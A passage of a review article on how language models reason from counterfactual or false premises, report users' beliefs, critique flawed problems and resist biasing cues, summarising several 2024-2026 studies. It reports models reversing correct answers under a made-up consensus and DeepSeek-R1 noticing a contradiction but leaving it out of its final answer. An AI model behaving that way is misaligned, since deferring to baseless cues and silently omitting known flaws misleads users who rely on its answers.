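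Longer reasoning did not close the gap between real and invented documents. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, scored 15.0 points higher than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on reasoning questions about real documents and 12.6 points higher on invented ones. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning effort and 4.4 at its highest. Step-by-step reasoning had removed most of the content effect on syllogisms, but this benefit does not automatically carry over to longer texts.

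Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested conflict between premises and stored knowledge more directly. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, problems from six collections and told them to reason only from the premises. The models averaged 72% when the material agreed with their stored knowledge and 58% when it didn't. Negation widened the gap to more than 30 points for some rules, such as the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B. Longer chains of reasoning did not widen it.

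### Changing one fact and keeping the rest

A model can solve a syllogism about dogs without using anything it knows about dogs. But the question "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" requires outside knowledge. The answer "Italy" depends on the fact that the tower is in Paris, which the question doesn't state. A model that draws only the conclusions its stated premises entail would abstain, although most people would consider Italy the right answer.

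To reach that answer, a model has to set aside one stored fact, that Paris is in France, and keep using another. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, call these two abilities contextual override and selective retrieval. They first tested both abilities by telling the model to assume that one event causes another, then asking it yes-or-no questions about causes. The assumption could relate to the model's stored knowledge in four ways.

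| The assumption | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90 to 100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60 to 75%; about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote the growth of cactuses? | Near 50%; slightly higher after fine-tuning |
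| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High; nearly perfect for GPT-5 Thinking |

These results are for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples with written-out reasoning also helped a great deal when the assumption was new, but very little when it contradicted stored knowledge. On assumptions that contradicted stored knowledge, the models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

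Some of these errors may come from the questions. To say that rain promotes the growth of cactuses, a model has to infer that larger deserts mean more cactuses and decide that the usual effects of rain on cactuses no longer apply. The assumption doesn't establish either point. One of the prompts also encouraged the model to extrapolate beyond the given context. A reader could reasonably answer "no", so near-chance accuracy here is weaker evidence of a failure to reason than it would be on a syllogism.

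### Ignoring the premise and following it blindly

Yamin and colleagues describe two ways of going wrong. A model can ignore the premise and answer from stored facts, or it can follow the premise blindly, even where it has no bearing on the question. Three questions tell these habits apart:

| Question | Ignoring the premise | Repeating the place in the premise | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak in Paris? | French | Spain | Spanish |
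| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Italy | Italy |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Canada | France |

Each bad habit leads to the right answer on one question, so a model that merely repeats a word from the prompt would get full marks on a test that contained only the second kind of question.

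To study how training produces these habits, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network used in large language models, from scratch on data from an artificial world. The models learned single facts, equivalent to "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in France", and some of the conclusions that follow from combining two facts. Training continued until the models could also work out two-fact conclusions they had never seen.

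The researchers fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of the three kinds of question. The models first learned to repeat whatever the premise named. That is always the right answer to questions of the second kind in this artificial world, so accuracy on those questions rose quickly, then fell with further training. Accuracy on questions with irrelevant premises never became high, even though they made up a third of the training questions. The models could combine a new premise with a stored fact, but they did not learn to tell when the premise was relevant.

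The researchers tested whether forgetting was the cause by fine-tuning the same models to write out the intermediate step of ordinary factual questions. The models reached 100% accuracy on this task, so the difficulty came from the counterfactual questions, not from fine-tuning itself.

Mixing the counterfactual questions into the first stage of training worked much better. Accuracy approached 100% even on the kind of question where the models did worst. Putting a special marker before the counterfactual questions made the models learn faster, but they reached about the same accuracy without it. When models first see these questions therefore seems to matter, at least for small models that know only the facts of an artificial world.

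The commercial models had the opposite problem from the fine-tuned small ones and tended to fall back on stored facts. Yamin and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train commercial models to be factually accurate. The small models, which leaned toward the prompt, had no such training. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of model also differ in size, knowledge and the questions they received.

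Yamin and colleagues also warn that training on counterfactuals, in either fine-tuning or pre-training, can reduce factual accuracy. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from questions with an irrelevant premise, which have ordinary factual answers. The fine-tuned small models did badly on these questions. Fine-tuning also lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on them, but it raised GPT-4o's. A direct test would ask the same model plain factual questions, with no premise, before and after the training.

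### Prompts and fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard what it knows. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 was prompted to ignore whether the statements were true. The model then answered "entailed" slightly less often, but the drop was similar whether or not it took the conclusion to be true, so the instruction did not reduce its bias.

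Joishy and colleagues had more success with a prompt that has the model first assess whether a statement, such as the conclusion, is factually believable, and only then whether it follows. This halved the gap between problems where believability and validity agree and problems where they conflict, from 14 points to 7, and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The order may help because the model has already assessed the facts by the time it assesses the argument.

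Fine-tuning is meant to make the separation permanent. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses attestation bias, a model's tendency to classify a premise as entailing a statement because it has memorized the statement as true. An entailment graph links predicates where one implies another, as "bought" implies "owns". The researchers automatically generated counterfactual reasoning examples and fine-tuned models on them.

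Cheng and colleagues' test changes the premise at random and leaves the conclusion alone. Suppose the original premise is "Google bought YouTube" and the conclusion is "Google owns YouTube". If the premise becomes "Google praised YouTube", the conclusion is still true but no longer follows, so a model that relies on memory will wrongly accept the inference. Their training significantly reduced such errors. It also improved results on ordinary inference tests and on versions with randomly replaced names, so the models had not simply become less likely to output "entailed".

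Several SemEval teams removed the familiar content instead. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with abstract placeholders in place of real-world names and reached 96.3% accuracy in English. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained mDeBERTaV3, a much smaller language model, on generated syllogisms and added a penalty for verdicts that depend on believability. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that training small models on a mixture of natural and symbolic language significantly lowered their bias.

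Placeholders suit syllogisms, where only the form of the argument matters. They work less well for the question about the Eiffel Tower, because replacing Paris and the tower with A and B leaves the model with no stored facts to retrieve, so it can't practice deciding which ones to keep.

### Translating the argument into symbols

A more drastic solution is to have an ordinary program judge validity instead of the model. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each syllogism in a standard form such as "All A are B. All B are C. All A are C." The program then identified the pattern and checked whether it was one of the 24 valid patterns out of 256 possible ones. Its input doesn't contain words like "cats" or "mammals", so their meaning can't influence the result.

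This gave perfect accuracy and no content effect on the English test. It did the same across the 12 languages once the model also translated words such as "all" and "no" into English. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that also achieved a perfect score.

The method's weak point is rewriting arguments into standard form. In an explanatory example from Muhamad and colleagues, the premises are that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and that any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline. The conclusion is that all cats are animals. The standard form printed beneath it means "All felines are animals. All cats are animals. All cats are felines." The original conclusion has become a premise, and both premises about chasing mice are missing. This may only be an error in the paper, but the lookup program could not have caught it. Both arguments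 are invalid, so the system would still have received full marks.

Irrelevant premises cause similar trouble, because the model has to choose which sentences to rewrite. Muhamad and colleagues found that the model sometimes rewrote an irrelevant sentence in the standard form, which could turn an invalid argument into a valid one. In English, the system judged validity with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for Gemini alone, but it was worse at identifying the necessary premises. Across the 12 languages, its accuracy on validity was 90.6%.

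Other teams used general-purpose logic software. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) combined five classifiers, based on Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B, with a solver as a tiebreaker. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reports that Qwen3-4B had limited ability and a high content effect on its own, but was useful for translating arguments for a theorem prover. It translated better into LaTeX, a mathematical notation common in training text, than into a format designed for the prover. A model can therefore contribute to a correct verdict that it couldn't reach alone, provided that there is a suitable logic to translate into.

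### Steering the activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the model's average activations over questions about validity and subtracted its average activations over questions about truth. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at one layer whenever the model judged an argument. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, this lowered its content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, and its accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%.

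Qwen3-14B's content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and its reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure may be a copying error, because it matches the main result for the same model reasoning step by step without steering. The researchers also picked the layer with the best combination of accuracy and content effect, which may make the gains look larger than they would be on new problems.

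Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, took the difference between activations that led to right verdicts and activations that led to wrong ones. They tested eight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. Adding a fixed multiple of this difference helped six of them but did nothing for two models with 3 billion parameters. These are some of the results, using a content effect measured in points, as at SemEval:

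| Model | Steering | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fixed | 58.2 | 73.6 | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed | 85.0 | 83.3 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 88.9 | 89.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Conditional | 77.8 | 92.6 | 17.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Conditional | 85.3 | 85.3 | 7.1 | 5.2 |

Fixed steering in one direction generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering in the other direction improved it on invalid ones. This observation led to conditional steering, which compares each new argument's activations with those of labeled training arguments. If most of the closest matches are valid, the method steers in the direction that helps with valid arguments, and otherwise in the opposite direction.

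That makes the large gain for Llama 3.2 3B harder to interpret. Before the method steers the model, the vote among the closest matches has already classified the argument as valid or invalid. The model's activations evidently contain useful information about validity, but the improvement may come mainly from a classifier that reads this information rather than from better reasoning by the model.

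The side effects varied by model. Steering made Llama 3.2 1B about 2% worse at predicting English text, as measured by perplexity, and Gemma 2 9B about 9% worse. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 53.6% to 56.4%, but lowered Gemma's from 62.2% to 52.2%. A correction computed on syllogisms can therefore make a model worse at other kinds of deduction, so a developer would have to check each model separately.

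Valentino and colleagues also put four solved examples in the prompt. This often worsened the results. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B's content effect rose from 14.4 to 65.1 points. Steering worked better than examples for most models, but it requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

Translation produced the best results on syllogisms and needs no access to the model's internals, though step-by-step reasoning may be enough for a strong model. Neither translation nor steering addresses the Eiffel Tower question, where the difficulty is choosing which stored facts to keep. Of these studies, only Yamin and colleagues trained models to make that choice, and they succeeded only with small transformers trained on counterfactuals from the start.

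### Open-ended questions and newer models

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested the most recent models in this group of studies. They selected and reworded 220 open-ended questions from public websites and forums, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. Half of the score depends on whether an answer's causal links are explicit and supported by its text. The other half depends on meeting a list of requirements specific to the question, including staying faithful to the premise.

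GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 scored between 52 and 55. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones. The grades correlated fairly well with those of human judges (0.83, compared with 0.94 between judges).

When the leading models in this test scored poorly, they more often accepted a false premise but failed to explain its consequences than drifted from the premise. Wang and colleagues examined the answers that scored below 60 and recorded how often each model drifted, for example by returning to assumptions that hold only in the real world. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers, 30.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 38.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gaps in the causal explanation were more common for every model, occurring in 49% to 70% of low-scoring answers.

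## Telling what a user supposes from what a user believes or asserts

In the puzzles about cats and dogs, a false premise was plainly a supposition. In conversation, someone who writes a false sentence may instead believe it, be repeating what others say, or take it for granted while asking about something else. Each case calls for a different response, and a model can tell them apart only by the wording and context.

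### One false sentence, four responses

The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon. A user could bring up the false claim in at least four ways:

| What the user writes | What the user does with the claim | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "Suppose the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Would a wider wall, otherwise just like it, be visible too?" | Supposes it | Go along. On that supposition, yes. |
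| "I believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Please record what I believe." | Believes it | Report the belief. Any correction comes separately. |
| "Experts say the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Is it?" | Passes on an assertion | Weigh the source. No, and unnamed experts are weak evidence that it is. |
| "Why is the Great Wall visible from the Moon when the pyramids are not?" | Takes it for granted | Object. It isn't visible, so there is nothing to explain. |

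In the first case the user wants to know what follows, and an explanation of eyesight wouldn't answer that. In the second, "you believe that the wall is visible" follows from the user's words whether or not it is. A correction is often useful too, but a teacher who is collecting common misconceptions may not want one.

"Experts say" is like the manager's word about the contract. How much it supports the claim depends on who the experts are, how often they have been right, and what other evidence there is.

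The last question presupposes, or takes for granted, that the wall is visible. Any direct answer to "why" accepts this, so the model has to either object to the claim or accept it. This case is the easiest to miss because no word marks the claim as doubtful.

Even a marker as clear as "suppose" can be misread. "Suppose that" introduces an assumption, but "I suppose that" expresses a hesitant belief. Someone who writes "suppose these mushrooms are edible; how long should I fry them?" may be about to eat them. A model can give the frying time, but it should also warn that nobody has identified the mushrooms.

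Developers' published rules for their models cover some of this. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions. Under those rules, answering within a framework that is clear from context is not lying, so a model can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. The same reasoning covers the question about the wider wall, but it doesn't settle the question about the mushrooms, where it is unclear whether the user is only supposing.

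OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganizes around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. Both principles favor treating a supposition as a supposition, but they are too general to decide a borderline case. Worked examples could help, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

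### Reporting a false belief

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) found that models often failed to confirm a belief the user had just stated. Their dataset, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. In one task, the prompt has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the options are "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". X is false in half of the questions, but the right answer is always "yes". When X was false, the models answered correctly 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the false belief belonged to someone other than the user.

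The later journal version covered 24 models. Those released from May 2024 onward, starting with GPT-4o, were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). When the belief was a third person's, as in "Mary believes that", false beliefs lowered the newer models' accuracy by only 1.6%. These models could evidently attribute a false belief to someone else but had difficulty when the belief was the user's. Suzgun and colleagues noted that the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

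Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested that explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave ten open-weight models the same 1,000 statements but replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "think", "am certain" and "was told". For each expression, they subtracted the models' accuracy on false claims from their accuracy on true ones. The gap was 28 points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt" it was −14, meaning the models were more accurate on false claims.

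A model that checks the claim instead of reporting the user's attitude would produce this reversal. If the user doubts something false, the model finds the doubt justified and answers "yes", which happens to be right. If the user doubts something true, it wrongly answers "no".

The models' reasoning traces fit this account. One user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and concluded that the answer was "no". Models checked the claim in this way in 42.9% of a sample of 9,000 traces. When the claim was false, they answered correctly 25.1% of the time if they had checked it and 75.8% of the time if they had not.

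To find out whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added one sentence to the prompt that either required the model to check the facts or told it that fact-checking wasn't its job. These are the average results, in percent:

| Expression | True claims, no instruction | False claims, no instruction | False claims, checking required | False claims, checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
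| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 86.2 | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 83.2 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 79.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 54.4 | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

Forbidding the check raised accuracy on false claims for every expression, and requiring it lowered accuracy. Forbidding the check also raised accuracy on true claims, so the models had not just switched from one kind of error to the other.

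The five largest models were at least 73% accurate, and usually over 90%, when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, the models' accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points. Perhaps "I am 100% confident" reads as an assertion about the world, which invites a correction, rather than as a report about the speaker, as "I am 80% confident" does.

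Nguyen and Salim confirm the original gap for "believe", but it measures one way of phrasing a belief and varies widely between models. It was 3 points for Gemma 3 27B, 14 for Qwen3.5-27B and 61 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a slightly larger model from the same family as Qwen3.5-27B. The cause also looks less like an inability to distinguish belief from fact than the journal title suggests, because adding one sentence to the prompt raised the ten models' average accuracy on false claims with "believe" from about 62% to 93%. Suzgun and colleagues had already noticed the corrections, and Nguyen and Salim add evidence that the fact-checking causes the errors.

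Their explanation doesn't account for the whole gap. When checking was forbidden, a gap of about 14 points remained for the four expressions in the table's first row, and 27 points for "vaguely remember". Some of the 27-point gap may come from the meaning of "remember" rather than from mistakes. Saying that someone remembers that X usually implies that X is true, so "no" is a defensible answer when X never happened. The tests covered only single exchanges with open-weight models, so they don't show whether GPT-4o and other commercial models fail for the same reason.

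Nguyen and Salim also tried to stop the checking inside the models by reducing attention to the claim (the weight a model gives to the claim's words as it writes its answer). In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at confirming that the user held a false belief rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at recognizing that the same claims were false fell only from 83% to 80%. Of the other nine models, one got worse and the rest improved by about a point at most.

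Forbidding fact-checking works better, but as Nguyen and Salim point out, it could also suppress corrections that a user needs. Developers would do better to train models to report the user's belief and then state the facts, as in "You believe that the wall is visible from the Moon, but it isn't."

### Objecting to a flawed premise

When a question takes something false for granted, the model should object without being asked to. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, call this ability premise critique and measure it with mathematics problems. They used GPT-4.1 to list each problem's premises and plant one of four kinds of flaw:

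- **A contradictory premise.** A library has 50 books. Half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish. The altered problem adds that 20% are in German.
- **A contradictory inference.** Mariah used a quarter of a skein of yarn, and a skein has 364 yards. The altered problem adds that she used 182 yards, though a quarter of 364 is 91.
- **A flawed partial solution.** The model has to continue from a step that contains a mistake.
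- **A distracting question.** The problem comes with a faulty solution, followed by a related question that doesn't concern the mistake.

There were 1,200 problems, 100 for each kind of flaw at each of three levels of difficulty. Each problem came in three versions: the original, the flawed version, and the flawed version with an instruction to check the premises for errors.

The library problem shows why a model should object to contradictory premises. If 10% of the books are in German, then 20 books are in Spanish, but if 20% are in German, then only 15 are. The premises entail both answers, so a model can derive "20" by valid steps without establishing how many books are in Spanish.

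Most of the same researchers built a version for programming in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). They took 600 standard coding tasks and corrupted each in three ways. The first inserted a comment or hint that contradicted what the code should do. The other two deleted information, either at random or by removing the premise ranked second in importance. Two thirds of these problems therefore test whether a model notices missing information rather than false information.

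Seven of the models took both tests. The table gives the percentage of flawed problems on which each model pointed out the flaw.

| Model | Mathematics, unprompted | Mathematics, told to check | Code, unprompted | Code, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 | 43 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 | 57 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 73.2 | 23 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 | 26 | 68 |
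| o3-mini | 14.4 | 73.2 | 16 | 68 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 | 12 | 71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.7 | 70.0 | 30 | 72 |

Among the 15 models tested, DeepSeek-V3 had the best unprompted result in mathematics (40.5%) and o4-mini had the worst (4.0%), but o4-mini did better than most once it had the instruction. Like the models that corrected users' beliefs, it could do the task but did a different one by default. In KaBLE the models checked facts when they should have reported a belief, while here they calculated when they should have checked. A single rule, such as "always check the facts" or "never check them", would fix one problem and worsen the other.

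Models also objected less often as the problems got harder. DeepSeek-V3 objected to about 48% of the flawed school-level problems but only 29% of the hardest ones. Models were best at spotting contradictory premises and worst at spotting errors in partial solutions.

Sometimes a model noticed the flaw but left it out of its answer, as often happens with missing premises. In its trace on the knitting problem, DeepSeek-R1 returned several times to the conflict between "a quarter of a skein" and "182 yards", then guessed that the fraction was there to distract and used 182 yards. Its final answer, 364 yards for Mariah and her grandmother together, didn't mention that the problem contradicted itself, so users who read only the answer would have no reason to check their figures.

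Newer models have replaced all of these. The tests are also narrower than the name "premise critique" suggests. A model can find the mathematical flaws from the text alone, but the question about the Great Wall and the pyramids doesn't contradict itself, so finding its error takes stored knowledge or outside evidence. The objection rates cover only flawed problems, so they don't show how often a model told to check would object to a sound one.

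### Training a model to ignore a cue

Models can also accept a claim too easily when the prompt says that other people believe it. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the Great Wall is not visible from space with the naked eye, then reversed its answer when the prompt included a made-up consensus that it is visible. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses this example to introduce Epistemic Independence Training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to resist cues that favor an answer without giving a reason, such as "90% of people choose B".

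The method depends on how often the cue is right in training. Suppose a batch has eight questions with two options each, all with a cue about what most people choose. If the cue is right six times, a model can score six by following it, without reading the questions. If the cue is always wrong, the model can score eight by choosing the other option each time. If the cue is right four times, the model scores four whether it always follows the cue or always goes against it, the same as guessing, and it can score higher only by working out the answers.

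Wang and colleagues used the balanced version, but they also tried training with cues that were always wrong. When the cue was wrong, the resulting Qwen3-4B model kept the answer it had given without a cue 84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%. But when the cue was right, that share fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. The model had partly learned to avoid the majority's answer, so its own answers still depended on what the majority said.

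The full reward has more parts. A right answer earns 1 point, with a bonus of 0.5 if the cue was wrong. Following a wrong cue costs 0.5, and giving a wrong answer when the cue was right costs 0.3. There is also 0.1 for keeping to the format, which the table leaves out. These are the average scores per question in the balanced batch:

| Strategy | Points for accuracy only | Full reward, cue right | Full reward, cue wrong | Full reward, average |
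|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| Oppose the cue | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Work out the answer | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Working out the answer is clearly best, but a model that can't do so gets a higher average reward by opposing the cue than by guessing. The cue therefore helps predict the full reward, even though it doesn't help predict accuracy. Suppose the model's own reasoning gives a probability r that the cue is right. The average reward is r − 0.5(1 − r) for agreeing with the cue and 1.5(1 − r) − 0.3r for opposing it. Agreeing gives the higher reward only if r is above about 0.61. With a neutral reward, the threshold would be 0.5.

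The extra penalties seem to be necessary in practice. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, training on balanced batches left the model's performance about the same, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to balancing alone.

The training set for Qwen3-4B had 4,637 questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and the only cues in it were about what the majority thinks. The test used 432 questions in other subjects, with cues that were not in the training set. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent. For option order, "right" means that the correct answer came first and "wrong" means that it came second.

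| Cue | Before training: right | Before training: wrong | After training: right | After training: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What most people think | 83.8 | 70.1 | 91.9 | 83.3 |
| What experts say | 82.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 75.6 |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 78.8 | 45.9 | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| Order of the options | 93.2 | 47.7 | 90.4 | 40.9 |

Without any cue, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.4%, so the training also made the model better at answering the questions. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong cues is therefore a better measure of independence than accuracy alone, because it would be zero if a model ignored the cue.

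For majority opinion, the difference fell from 13.7 points to 8.6. The trained model also answered more questions correctly when the majority was wrong than the untrained Qwen3-14B, which scored 75.2%. But for expert opinion, the difference grew from 9.4 points to 12.3. That growth could be chance in a test of this size, but successful transfer would have reduced the difference. There was some transfer on another measure, since the model kept its original answer despite a wrong expert 72.9% of the time, up from 68.5%.

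The largest gain was on irrelevant details, such as a remark that someone enjoys Italian food. This gain is hard to interpret because it is unclear how such a remark favors one answer over another. The order of the options mattered even more after training than before.

The results on other benchmarks are mixed too. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy under a wrong expert cue rose from 26.5% to 43.0%. The model scored 85.0% when nobody suggested an answer, so such cues could still mislead it on a large share of the questions.

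The conference version of the paper, *Treat Bias as Noise* (2026), describes the aim as teaching models that cues are unreliable, rather than teaching them to follow or reject cues.

### Copying the model's own unbiased reasoning

An earlier method needs no reward or answer key. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-3.5 questions without suggesting an answer and saved its reasoning. They then added a user remark suggesting a randomly chosen answer, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce its original reasoning. Because the random suggestions were sometimes right, the model could not learn to reject every suggestion.

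On new kinds of task, the model initially chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the user suggested it. Training reduced this difference to 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own answers to prompts without cues. For eight other biases that were absent from training, the average difference fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control.

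The transfer varied widely. The model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" fell from 50% to 17%. But when the prompt contained a full argument for a wrong answer, the effect fell only from 67 points to 59. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies faulty steps from the argument, whereas most of the other cues just draw it toward an answer. The effect of option order barely changed, from 51% to 49%, perhaps because the prompt contains no remark that the model could learn to ignore. Wang and colleagues' method also failed on option order.

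When MMLU questions included a cue favoring a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 gave a logically valid argument for that answer in 27.2% of its responses. Consistency training lowered this to 15.1%. A solver that only checks whether each step follows would accept all of these arguments. Comparing the model's answers with and without the cue reveals the bias even if nobody knows the right answer.

If the model's original answer was wrong, however, consistency training makes it more likely to repeat the mistake. Epistemic Independence Training avoids this by rewarding correct answers, but it requires questions whose correct answers are already known.

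Wang and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning tends to teach a model only to sound independent. In their comparison, 89% of the fine-tuned model's traces contained phrases about thinking for itself, but only 12% brought in relevant knowledge. One question asked for the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors, and the majority suggested the right answer, 900. The fine-tuned model wrote that popular opinion should not influence it, did no factoring and answered 100, which has only two. After reinforcement learning, 87% of the traces brought in relevant knowledge.

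This criticism may not apply to consistency training. Chua and colleagues took their target answers from prompts without cues, so the answers contained only the model's ordinary reasoning about the question, with no declarations of independence. Wang and colleagues did not include consistency training in their comparison, and the two methods were evaluated on different models and tests, so their percentages don't show which works better.

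### When the source is reliable

A cue that is right half the time on two-option questions carries no information, so a model is right to ignore it. Real sources are often more accurate. Suppose a model's own reasoning gives a 30% chance that answer B is right, and a source that is right 90% of the time recommends B. If the source's errors are independent of the model's, the odds of B rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of about 79%, so the model should choose B.

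Training on balanced cues therefore risks teaching a model to ignore a pharmacist as readily as a fake poll. Wang and colleagues tested for this by adding only correct expert endorsements. These raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77.3% to 84.7% before training, and from 76.7% to 89.3% after training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to verify what experts say rather than reject it.

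The test suggests that the model hadn't started to reject experts, but every endorsement was right, so a model that deferred to experts without checking would also have done well. The result also fits poorly with the paper's definition of independence, under which the model's answer should be the same with or without the cue.

One alternative would be to vary the sources' reliability and put their track records in the prompt. A reward for accuracy would then favor using the records, following a source that has been right 18 times out of 20 and ignoring one that has been right 10 times. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) provides evidence that models can already do this. Guan gave six models the records of two villagers who forecast a river's level, one right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. The models then gave a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence, on a scale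 of 0 to 100, when it came from the better forecaster.

Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster more about the natural causes of other events, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever. They gave almost no extra credence when the same person blamed spirits. Someone's skill at forecasting a river is little evidence that they know what caused a fever, whether they blame goat pens or spirits, so it isn't obvious that the models should have extended their trust at all.

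Without a track record, the models relied on cruder signals. Guan attributed meaningless New Age statements to either a physicist or a spiritual leader and had the models rate their credibility, both as themselves and in the role of particular survey participants. The spiritual leader got the higher rating in ten of the twelve combinations of model and role, though people in an earlier survey had found the physicist more credible. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the physicist got the higher rating in ten of the twelve. The new statements were just as meaningless, so the ratings depended on how well the wording fitted the speaker's occupation, which doesn't show whether a claim is true.

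## Checking the premises against outside evidence

A solver can confirm that every step of an argument is valid even when the premises are false. If the manager has the wrong date for the contract, "30 days' notice" still follows from that date. To catch the mistake, a developer has to find the premises a trace relies on, work out where each one comes from, and check it against evidence. The developer can then use the results as a reward in training.

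### Finding the premises

Unlike generated logic problems, which come with a list of premises, ordinary reasoning traces leave many of their premises unstated. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) recovers the missing ones with a language model and a solver.

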